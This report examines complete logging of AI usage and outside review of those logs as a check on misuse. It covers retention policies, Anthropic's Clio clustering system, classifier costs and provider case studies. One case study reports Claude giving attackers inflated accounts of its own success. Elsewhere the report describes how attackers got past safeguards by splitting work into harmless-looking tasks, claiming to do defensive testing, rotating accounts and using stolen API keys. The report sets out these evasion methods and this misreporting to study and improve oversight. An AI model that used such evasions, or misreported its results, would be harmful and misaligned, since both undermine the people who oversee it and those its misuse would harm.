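# Independent review of complete AI usage logs to detect misuse

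## What complete logging and outside review mean

Independent review of complete usage logs is a proposed safeguard against the misuse of AI models. The company that runs a model would record every use of it, and someone outside the company would search the whole record for misuse and anything else unusual. Several large companies already keep some record of what customers ask their models, often for about a month, and search it themselves.

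A provider is the company that runs a model and serves it to users, whether or not it trained the model. Its usage log stores prompts, outputs, the account, the time, the model version, and any tool calls, which are instructions the model sends to other software, such as to run a program or fetch a web page. Misuse is use of a model for harm or against the rules that govern its use. An anomaly is any use that departs from an expected pattern, whether or not it is harmful. For example, a hundredfold overnight rise in a customer's traffic is an anomaly, but the customer may only have launched a popular app.

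The safeguard requires three things. First, the provider must record every use by every user, without sampling, which is called full-population logging. Second, insiders must be unable to secretly change the record or keep things out of it. Third, the reviewer must be a third party who answers to neither the provider nor the user.

Suppose an engineer at an AI provider uses the company's model to plan a theft of customers' data. If the provider logs its customers' usage but not its staff's, a reviewer will find no record of the planning. If the log covers staff but the engineer can edit it, she can delete her entries before anyone reviews them. If the log is complete and she can't alter it, but only her employer reads it, the plan may well be discovered, but by a company with reasons to keep it quiet. And if the chief executive planned the theft, the reviewer would work for the person under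 review.

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to the provider's systems, which includes both the engineer and the chief executive. An AI agent can be an insider too. *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, by a former OpenAI employee, points out that AI companies use their own unreleased models to write security-critical code and analyse safety tests. Such a model can therefore have much the same access as the engineer.

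A complete log records every use of the AI system. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable, though it may not prevent them. A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete if the provider never recorded some uses.

### From billing records to full transcripts

Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, set out early on how a provider might search its own records for misuse. They were writing before ChatGPT, about ready-made services such as face recognition and translation, which customers reach through an API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). They sorted the material into layers, and the layers carry over to language models with little change:

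- Metadata: the time, the account, the client's internet address, the size of the request. A provider that bills by use has much of this already, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for their vision services by the call or the image. Metadata tell a reviewer who used how much, and when.
- The request, which for a language model is the prompt plus any files. Here the reviewer can see what the user was after.
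- The response. Without it a reviewer cannot tell a request that the model refused from one that it fulfilled.
- By-products of processing, such as the numerical encoding of a face. The nearest thing in a current language model is the reasoning text it generates before it answers.
- Derived data, such as a profile of a customer's typical use. A reviewer can hold a customer's new activity against that profile, or against the profiles of other customers.

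Javadi and colleagues list five warning signs for vision services. A high rate of face-detection requests, a possible sign of population surveillance, can be detected from metadata alone. Detecting the other four requires content, or at least counts taken from it: crowds in a single image, many different faces over time, repeated searches for one person, and objects on a blacklist. Some patterns appear only across services. For example, a customer who runs the same pictures through object detection to find placards and through face detection to find people may be screening a protest. Javadi and colleagues stress that all of these patterns justify only a closer look, and they report no test on real traffic.

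Tool calls came later and are harder to log completely. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a guide for API customers, lists tools that let the company's model Claude run commands, edit files or operate a computer. These tools run in the customer's environment, and the screenshots and files from computer use stay there. The provider can log Claude's command and what the customer's software sent back, but it has no direct record of what the command did to someone else's server.

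For what is commercially available now, the fullest survey is Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use. Six of them are forms of monitoring, and Ansari rates four of the six as currently deployable:

- counts of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) for each request;
- separate counts for stored text that the model reuses and for its internal reasoning;
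- a record of the region that served the request;
- account identity with request tracing.

A fifth form records which internal components of a model each request activates. This is technically feasible, but no provider in the survey offers it to customers. The sixth form measures the energy each request uses, and no existing product does this.

Most of that is metering. Only account identity with request tracing leads to what people typed, through the prompt logs that providers keep to investigate abuse. "Currently deployable" is also a low bar: it means that a major provider has the commercial basis in production, and Ansari assesses resistance to adversaries separately. There the results are poor. Almost every mechanism depends on a cooperative operator. Against a state-level operator running its own servers, Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty as inadequate and none as adequate. (These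 are one author's judgements. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms and agreed on five, differing by one step on the others.)

According to Ansari, OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning text, so a reviewer who works from customers' copies sees less than OpenAI could. Models also sometimes write reasoning that does not match the computation behind the answer, so even a complete transcript is not a reliable account of why the model did what it did.

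### What large providers keep by default

The most common retention period is thirty days. Ansari relies on vendor documentation captured on 22 May 2026. OpenAI's API data guide, as of November 2026, gives the same default that Ansari recorded. Anthropic gives two accounts, one in its November 2026 API guide and one in the June 2026 version of its help page *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The figure for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud comes from a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's support forum (Singh, 2025) and may be out of date. The Google periods come only from Ansari.

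| Service | What the provider keeps | How long | Exemptions | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses, classifier results | Up to 30 days, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it | Content of customers with approved retention controls | OpenAI, Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic API, most models | Accounts differ: no conversation content, or inputs and outputs | None, or up to 30 days | Customers with a zero-retention agreement | Anthropic, Nov 2026; Anthropic, June 2026 |
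| Anthropic API, "Covered Models" (Claude Fable and Mythos, versions 5 to 5.2) | Prompts and outputs | 30 days, as a condition of use | Only with Anthropic's express authorisation | Anthropic, Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic API, flagged exchanges | Inputs and outputs; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Zero retention does not prevent it | Anthropic, Nov 2026; Anthropic, June 2026 |
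| Google Vertex AI, standard | Prompts, when a classifier flags suspicious activity | 90 days | Customers who opt out; customers under a master agreement | Ansari, May 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI, designated advanced models | Prompts | 60 days | Standard opt-out not listed for this tier | Ansari, May 2026 |
| Azure OpenAI | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Customers approved for modified monitoring | Singh, Feb 2025 |

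The two Anthropic accounts may be compatible, since storing nothing is consistent with deleting everything "within 30 days". But the newer guide's settings menu lists 30-day retention as "standard", and the guide offers zero retention as a separate arrangement that customers must request. Anthropic's documentation doesn't make clear what data the company keeps by default for its less capable models.

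Some usage goes unlogged even where logging is the default. OpenAI keeps no abuse-monitoring logs of speech transcription, speech translation or its moderation service for any customer. Google's standard tier is further from complete logging, because a prompt enters the 90-day log only if an automatic classifier (a program that scores text for signs of misuse) flags it. Reviewers of that log therefore cannot find misuse that the classifier missed.

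A classifier's recall is the share of misuse that it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If a log contains 100 cases of misuse and a classifier raises 200 flags, 80 of them correct, its recall is 80 per cent and its precision 40 per cent. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all uses that are misuse, because when misuse is rarer, more of the conversations are innocent and can set off false alarms.

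Thirty days is a short retention period for detecting misuse that develops slowly. Cross-session misuse shows only when someone reads several conversations or accounts together. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives examples such as people who repeatedly probe a model's safeguards, coordinate across accounts, or pass off threats as routine research. If the first conversation expires before the last one happens, nobody can connect the two. Storage alone can hardly explain the short periods, since Anthropic keeps an activity feed for six years for organisations that use its products. In consumer products, the user often decides how long a chat is kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company removes a chat from its back-end systems within 30 days after the user deletes it.

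### Uses that escape the log

The largest gap in complete logging is the use of open-weight models on people's own machines, which no provider controls. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) write in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that a cloud company hosting such a model receives the traffic and could log it. They add that when individuals or firms run the model themselves, the hosts are small and scattered, and usage data becomes difficult to collect at scale. Ansari writes that a model on a consumer's computer with no network supervisor has "no shared monitoring substrate at all". Complete logging at every commercial provider would still miss this use, and a user who expects a reviewer has a reason to switch to a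 local model if one is good enough for the purpose.

The records of a closed model's use can also be spread across several companies. A reviewer with everything on Anthropic's own servers would not have a record of every use of Claude, because customers can also reach it through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Where the cloud company operates the service, it processes the data, and for Covered Models the 30-day record stays in its environment. Application developers hold another part of the record, since they receive the data of the people who use their apps.

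Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic both grant it by approval, and OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs while leaving more product features available. Anthropic still retains safety classifier results for such customers, and OpenAI keeps images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI may also withdraw the terms for particular customers and models to investigate severe risks. The text of exchanges that the classifier let through is not kept, so nobody can later check whether the classifier was right. OpenAI acknowledges that its existing ZDR-compatible systems judge each interaction separately, which makes them poorly suited to detecting misuse that spans several sessions. During 2026, providers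 came to differ over whether customers should get their most capable models on these terms.

*AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* reviews the companies' public statements, concludes that their own use of their models appears largely unmonitored, and advises readers to assume so unless a company specifically says otherwise. That conclusion is inferred from what companies have not said, and the essay dates from 2025 at the latest. Unmonitored internal use would matter because internal users can reach unreleased models and the systems that hold the log. At a minimum, the essay asks companies to log all internal use of frontier models, analyse the logs afterwards for signs of scheming (an AI system covertly working against its operators), and follow up what they find. Its stronger proposal adds controls that can intervene while the model is working.

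### Who holds the record and who reads it

To understand what a logging and review arrangement covers, we need to know what goes into the record, who holds it, who reviews it, and who could alter it or leave something out. For an ordinary customer of OpenAI's API, the record contains prompts, responses and classifier results for up to 30 days. OpenAI holds and reviews the record. It also writes and deletes the entries, so outsiders have to trust that the record is complete.

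A third-party reviewer is only partly independent of a provider that pays it and can replace it. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives, and that independent reviewers need both access and funding.

Leaving review to the provider also creates an incentive problem. Javadi and colleagues noted that EU law, as it stood in 2020, could shield a passive host from liability for illegal material as long as the host did not know about it, so a provider might prefer to "play dumb". They also found a circular problem in data-protection law. To process sensitive personal data, a provider would probably need the explicit consent of the people concerned, but it could not identify them without first processing the data. Legislation that required monitoring, with safeguards, might provide another legal basis.

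Some designs try to let a program search private text without showing it to staff. They can run the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. They can pair this with attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which program is running there. In May 2026, none of the four vendors in Ansari's survey offered TEE-protected access to its models through its ordinary API.

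Ansari's evidence of 22 May 2026 also doesn't show any of the four providers giving an outside reviewer its complete usage logs. Ansari's definition of account identity and request tracing includes access for regulators or auditors "under documented procedures", but the products listed under it are more limited: security and compliance certifications, identity documents that Anthropic collects in some circumstances, and audit logs that let customers inspect activity in their own accounts. This doesn't show that no such arrangement exists, because a private agreement between a provider and a reviewer might not appear in public documentation, and one could have begun since May.

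## Misuse that providers have found in their own logs

The best evidence that reading usage logs finds misuse comes from providers who searched their own. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found these accounts.

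These cases show that reviewing logs can uncover serious misuse. But in all of them the provider wrote, held and reviewed the log itself, so they don't show whether an outsider would have found more or whether anything was missing from the log.

### How Clio sorts conversations

A classifier looks for the kinds of misuse its makers had in mind, usually in one conversation at a time. Anthropic's Clio works the other way round: it groups similar conversations, and people then look at the groups for anything odd. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that was meant to show how people use Claude without staff having to read their chats. It works in six steps:

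1. **Extracting facets.** For each conversation in a sample, Clio records attributes, or "facets". It can count the number of turns directly. For the topic, a model reads the conversation and writes a short description, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. **Clustering.** Clio turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the points into groups around a set of centres.
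3. **Dropping small clusters.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cut-off.
4. **Summarising.** A model reads some of the conversations in each cluster and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. **Checking for private information.** A model grades each summary from 1 (it contains names, locations or other direct identifiers) to 5 (only general details). Clio removes the clusters that fail.
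6. **Arranging.** Clio sorts thousands of clusters into a hierarchy and a map, which analysts can colour by growth rate or by how often a safety classifier flagged the conversations.

"Private" here covers anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's sorting on 19,476 artificial chats they had generated on known topics. Clio put 94 per cent of them in the right broad category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of the final clusters contained private data. A run over 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation.

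The 94 per cent figure measures how well Clio sorts artificial chats by topic when nobody is trying to hide anything, not what share of misuse it finds. The privacy result also needs caution, because Anthropic switches off two of the protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. In those runs Clio keeps small clusters, since discarding them could hide a fraud ring that uses only a few accounts. It also skips the check on the summaries, and staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Anthropic restricts the results to a small number of authorised staff, some of whom may then read the suspicious conversations. Clio therefore shows that a provider can study ordinary use with little exposure of private text. When a provider looks for misuse, Clio reduces how much staff have to read, but they still read some private conversations.

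### What Clio caught and what the classifiers missed

Tamkin and colleagues report three groups of accounts that Anthropic removed after Clio drew attention to them. In the first, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that this was coordinated abuse once they looked at the accounts together. In the second, many accounts used an identical, elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic doesn't generally remove an account for a single violation of that kind, and it banned these accounts because they were coordinated. The third group was reselling access to Claude, which Anthropic detected from a large volume of traffic across several accounts.

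These offences are fairly mild, but the keyword case is useful evidence because it is one of the clearest published examples of cross-session misuse. Even a perfect reviewer would have found nothing to report if they had seen each conversation separately.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was. They then compared the average score in each cluster with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and the researchers looked for errors in the clusters where the measures disagreed.

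The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details and so resembles an attempt to track someone. They also flagged harmless programming questions that touched on security or networking, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

In the other direction, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit. They flagged 60 per cent of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 per cent in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Those two figures look like recall, but they aren't quite. Some conversations in each cluster may have been within the rules, and Tamkin and colleagues treated the Claude model's score as the truth, so a kind of misuse that fooled both the model and the classifiers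 would not show up at all. (A missed flag also doesn't mean that the user got what they wanted, since Claude may have refused.)

Anthropic used the same method when it didn't know what to expect. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff then ran Clio over a large sample of the conversations in which Claude had operated one, and acted against some accounts. In the months before the 2024 US elections, they did the same with conversations about American politics. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign material, which Anthropic's rules didn't allow.

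Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so it is no use for finding one person who asks once for help with something catastrophic. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that Clio can't prove that a pattern is absent.

By 2026 Anthropic was describing a wider set of methods. Its Threat Intelligence team follows particular actors in depth, and the company builds automated detections from the habits the team finds. For the study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity and used the results to update its classifiers and "probes", which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input rather than its text. Outsiders know about this work mostly from case studies. These describe what an actor was trying to do in much more detail than Clio's clusters did, but they can't replace a test whose right answers are known beforehand.

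### Three campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known detection. A group that Anthropic labels GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used the company's programming tool Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. It got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work. The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate on their own, and the operators told Claude that it was helping with defensive security testing.

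Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of "the sustained nature of the attack". At its peak, the group was sending several requests per second. Anthropic doesn't say whether its systems reacted to the volume, the content or both, which matters for anyone designing a log. Metadata alone would show a pace that no human could keep up, but if detection depended on what the requests had in common, a reviewer would have needed the text.

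Anthropic gives no start date either. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, places the whole campaign in September 2025, which would mean Anthropic noticed it within about two weeks. But MITRE may have dated the campaign by the month it was detected. Some intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic noticed.

Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on a system to spot autonomous attacks earlier. So the usage logs also helped investigators find the victims after the operation had been detected. But an investigator who believed the transcripts would have overestimated the damage, because Claude had often exaggerated its successes to the attackers, for instance by claiming to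 have obtained passwords that didn't work.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. A custom program sent Claude requests for fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches, an average of three to four per account. Each account might therefore have stayed below a usage limit.

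Anthropic found the operation through its "internal investigations". It doesn't say what the first clue was or how long the operation had been running. It banned the accounts and shared identifying details with the platforms that carried the videos. Because it expected the operator to come back, it also built ways to detect the operator's habits.

The most serious of these campaigns involved a group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic says that the group used Claude Code in place of human engineers to write guidance software, and divided the work so that no single session revealed its full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. The group fired a guided rocket in a test that apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to ask about the cause.

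Anthropic again credits an internal investigation into suspected weapons development, without naming the signal or the starting date. The group's work had gone on long enough to reach a field test. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed information to public and private partners. By then the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran offline without Claude, so it could keep using the toolkit after the ban.

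### How much a reviewer has to read together

The Yemeni case and an Iranian one in the same report support the claim that some misuse shows only across sessions. In the Iranian case, one person used free accounts spread over 16 single-user organisations to build malware and a phishing site. Claude refused this person's plainly malicious requests nine times out of ten. Anthropic says its safeguards did worse when the work arrived in later sessions as small web-development requests that looked harmless individually.

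In the GTG-1002 case, each job looked innocent on its own, which shows that a reviewer needs to see more than single requests. The case doesn't show that a reviewer needs several sessions, because a long enough stretch of one session might have been sufficient. Anthropic hasn't published the transcripts needed to check this.

The Bangladeshi case fits the claim even less well. A single batch of fabricated political stories already looks like misuse, particularly when it comes from a program called "fake_news_3.py". Reading the 29 accounts together mainly showed that one person was responsible and how much they had produced. Several of the surveillance cases are similar. One China-based operator told Claude to play a public-opinion analyst serving the Chinese government and asked for briefings that treated dissidents as threats. Anyone who read one of those conversations could have seen the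 problem. In another case, Anthropic concedes that Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it. Reviewing a single session better would have helped more there than reading more sessions together.

Anthropic's investigators had already put the Yemen sessions together when they concluded that no single session was enough, and almost anything looks more innocent when you remove context you already have. A fairer test would mix these sessions with ones from real engineers, give each session separately to reviewers who didn't know the outcome, and compare their verdicts with those of reviewers who saw the whole set.

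The simplest way to join sessions together is to group them by account, but this fails when someone uses an account that isn't theirs. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations ran his campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys (the secret codes that identify paying customers), and mixed his requests with those of the keys' owners. A complete log would have listed all his requests under innocent customers' names, so a reviewer would have had to notice that a customer was behaving out of character.

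Linking accounts also exposes people's legitimate work. Anthropic tied nine accounts to a small Russian team that was building software for attack drones. Eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance jobs, which the reviewers presumably learned by looking at those accounts.

The drone team began in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic's reporting period ended in August, so the operation lasted three and a half months at most. A French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites made a visible mistake on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic counts this operation among those it disrupted from December onwards, so it banned the network's Claude account at least eleven weeks after the mistake. A provider that kept its logs for only 30 days would have deleted the conversations behind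 those articles by then.

Even a provider with complete logs of its own users may see only part of a user's misuse. OpenAI noticed in October 2025 that more of the actors it banned seemed to be using several AI models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes an influence operator who did the same. Tips between companies can partly fill this gap. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its platform after an earlier ban, and Anthropic then found a single user producing fake grassroots posts about Kenyan politics in batches of exactly 50. A reviewer with access to both companies' logs could have made that connection without a tip.

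### Tumbler Ridge

The worst known failure in this area was in deciding what to do about misuse after a provider had found it.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, and then five children and a teacher at a school, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that systems that scan for misuse had detected the account. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, says her ChatGPT conversations described scenarios involving gun violence.

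Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, and contacted the police only after the attack. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for failing to alert them. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

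The log and the scanning worked here, at least in June. The dispute is about the threshold for reporting to the police. *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports that, two weeks after the attack, OpenAI said it would have passed the messages to the police under its revised rules.

That doesn't prove the old threshold was unreasonable when OpenAI applied it. To judge that, we would need to know how many other people had written similar things and how many of them went on to hurt anyone. If the threshold were low enough to catch this case, the police might also go to the homes of many people who were writing fiction or venting. We also don't know what the police would have done with a report in June, but they would have had more than seven months to act, and OpenAI alone decided not to involve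 them.

Detection also failed after the ban. CIPPIC says the shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, and eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* also reports a second account. A cross-session review should link accounts that belong to one person, as Anthropic did when it linked 29 accounts in the Bangladeshi case.

An outside reviewer might have made a difference if they had a lower threshold than OpenAI's or a duty to tell the police. A reviewer who applied OpenAI's threshold would probably have made the same decision. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) explains that American law allows a provider to disclose messages in an emergency, when it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but places it under no clear obligation to do so. The attack happened in Canada, where other rules apply. Outside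 review therefore needs agreed rules on what the reviewer reports and to whom.

A ban can also come too late to achieve much. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped further design work with Claude, but the finished platform kept running because it used a different AI model on local computers.

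### The cases nobody published

The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only misuse that providers noticed. To calculate a review's recall, we would need to know how much misuse there was in total, which we can't work out from a list of caught cases. OpenAI's 40 networks would represent 80 per cent recall if there had been 50 in total, but 4 per cent if there had been 1,000.

The published cases aren't a fair sample of the misuse that providers catch. Anthropic says it chose the "most notable and novel" activity for its September 2026 report, and that these cases are not typical. Ordinary scams and clumsy attempts may be far more common, and they may be easier or harder to detect.

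There is some direct evidence that Anthropic misses misuse. The company traces two of the nine influence operations in that report to outside tips, although the conversations in both cases went through its own systems. OpenAI sent the tip about the Kenyan operation. Researchers who track the Wagner mercenary group sent the one about Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic. Two in nine is not a reliable estimate of the share Anthropic misses, because outside researchers find campaigns that reach the public, and someone who uses a model to plan a theft or design a weapon may leave nothing for them to find.

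A review that finds no misuse is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, in the same period, and it cites the extra safeguards on them. The safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would have reported the same result if its review had missed all the cyber misuse on those models.

Providers could learn more about recall than they publish. They could plant realistic test cases in the log without telling the reviewers and count how many the reviewers find, though this would measure recall only for the kinds of misuse the testers thought of. They could also read a random sample closely, as Anthropic did when it used Clio to check its classifiers. Random sampling works for common misuse, but the sample might have to be enormous to contain a single case of very rare misuse.

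Providers also have reasons not to look for misuse. De Mello Barreto warns that a law which only requires companies to report the misuse they discover may encourage some of them to discover less. US law on child sexual abuse material already works this way, since companies must report what they find but have no duty to search. He also expects that some AI companies might adopt designs that make monitoring difficult, such as models that run on the user's own device. The Tumbler Ridge case could make avoiding monitoring more tempting. OpenAI faced questions about what it had known because it had scanned the account, and a company that had never scanned would have had less to explain.

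When Tamkin and colleagues described Anthropic's use of Clio for safety, it covered consumer accounts and a subset of traffic from customers who connect directly to Anthropic's API. It excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements, so it could not detect misuse in their conversations. Those agreements explain the exclusion, which may be innocent, but these organisations are also customers that a provider would not want to lose.

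Misuse by the providers' own staff is even harder to find in this evidence. Anthropic's September 2026 list of actors consists of suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. It has no category for AI company employees.

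## How much of a log can be reviewed

A provider can store every conversation and screen them all with a program at modest cost, but people can read only a tiny fraction. Whether that fraction is enough depends mostly on how rare the misuse is and how often the program flags innocent conversations.

United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 at about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, from over 700 million weekly users. Reporter.gr's *OpenAI*, citing CNBC, gives more than 3 billion messages a day for a similar number of users. By July 2026 OpenAI had over 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). At the 2025 rates per user, they would send roughly 3.6 to 4.3 billion messages a day.

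Storing that much text is easier than reviewing it. ETV Bharat's *ಸುಂದರ್ ಪಿಚೈ ಹೊಸ ದಾಖಲೆ* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, Google's APIs for its own models were processing 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier. At that rate, or about 46 trillion tokens a day, thirty days of text would fill about 5.5 petabytes, assuming four bytes per token, a common rule of thumb for English. If storage cost $20 per terabyte per month (an assumed price, not Google's), keeping that text would cost about $110,000 a month. Google's cloud business took in $30.7 billion in the latest quarter. Images, video and backups would make the cost much larger, but probably not large enough to matter to Google.

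Reviewers cannot read every conversation. At ten minutes each, a billion conversations would take 167 million hours, which is a day's work for about 21 million people.

### Screening everything by machine

The obvious way to screen a conversation is to ask a second language model whether it looks like misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of running a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. Smaller models are cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this kind added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the system's successor adds about 1 per cent.

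*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the savings in compute to a two-stage system that looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything by itself.

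In an early version, the first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. It had to process all the traffic, so it accounted for 77 per cent of the system's computation, although it passed only 10 per cent of traffic on to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a linear probe, which computes a score by multiplying the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while writing) by learned weights and adding up the results. For one open-weight model, the probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

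Anthropic tried the new system on live traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. It used 3.5 per cent as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers.

Google has also deployed probes, which look for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. Sending only a probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

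An outside reviewer might not be able to use probes, because they need the model's activations, which a text log doesn't contain. The reviewer could recreate the activations by running each conversation through the same model again, but that requires access to the model's weights and uses much of the computation that probes would save. Alternatively, the provider could record its probes' scores in the log, but the reviewer would have to trust them.

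A reviewer who has only text would pay more. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of attacks on websites, calculates that screening ten million short web requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year with Jev, a fast model, and $614,000 with Clef, a more expensive one. Screening a billion requests a day would cost about $9 million a year with Jev or $61 million with Clef. Chatbot conversations would probably cost more to screen, since most are longer than a web request. At the price Anthropic reported for Clio in 2024, a billion conversations a day would cost about $180 million a year, though Clio does more than screen.

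Two-stage screening can also miss misuse that the second stage would have caught on its own. *Escalate or Close* tested this by placing cheaper filters before the second stage, Jev, and forwarding only the most suspicious 20 per cent of traffic. On one family of attacks absent from the training data, Jev alone caught 99 per cent. Adding a simple filter based on short sequences of text reduced this to 19 per cent.

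The system did much better with a different filter, which scored how unusual each request was. It caught at least 89 per cent of the attacks in every unfamiliar family. But on a set of recent attacks it caught 73 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for Jev alone, and it caught only 29 per cent of the login-bypass attacks in that set. The filter had given most of the login-bypass attacks the same score as harmless traffic. A claim that every conversation was screened may therefore mean only that a very crude program looked at each one.

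### Why most flags are false

The following calculation is illustrative. Its numbers are round ones chosen to show how the arithmetic works, not estimates for any provider.

Suppose users have 1 billion conversations a day with a model, and 1,000 of these are misuse, a base rate of one in a million. A first classifier flags 99 per cent of the misuse (its recall) and 0.1 per cent of the innocent conversations (its false-alarm rate). It therefore flags 990 cases of misuse, along with about 1 million innocent conversations. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are misuse, is about 0.1 per cent, even though it classifies about 99.9 per cent of all conversations correctly.

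A second classifier then checks everything the first one flagged. It keeps 90 per cent of the true flags and 1 per cent of the false ones, which leaves 891 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Precision rises to about 8 per cent. If a person spends ten minutes on each flag, reading them all takes about 1,800 hours a day, the work of about 227 people on eight-hour shifts. The system misses 109 cases, ten at the first stage and 99 at the second.

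The general formula is

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate. For the two stages together, *r* is 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891 and *f* is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. The table shows what happens when either the base rate or the first classifier's false-alarm rate changes tenfold.

| Scenario | True flags left | False flags left | Precision | Hours of reading a day |
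|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 891 | 10,000 | 8% | 1,800 |
| Misuse ten times as common | 8,910 | 10,000 | 47% | 3,150 |
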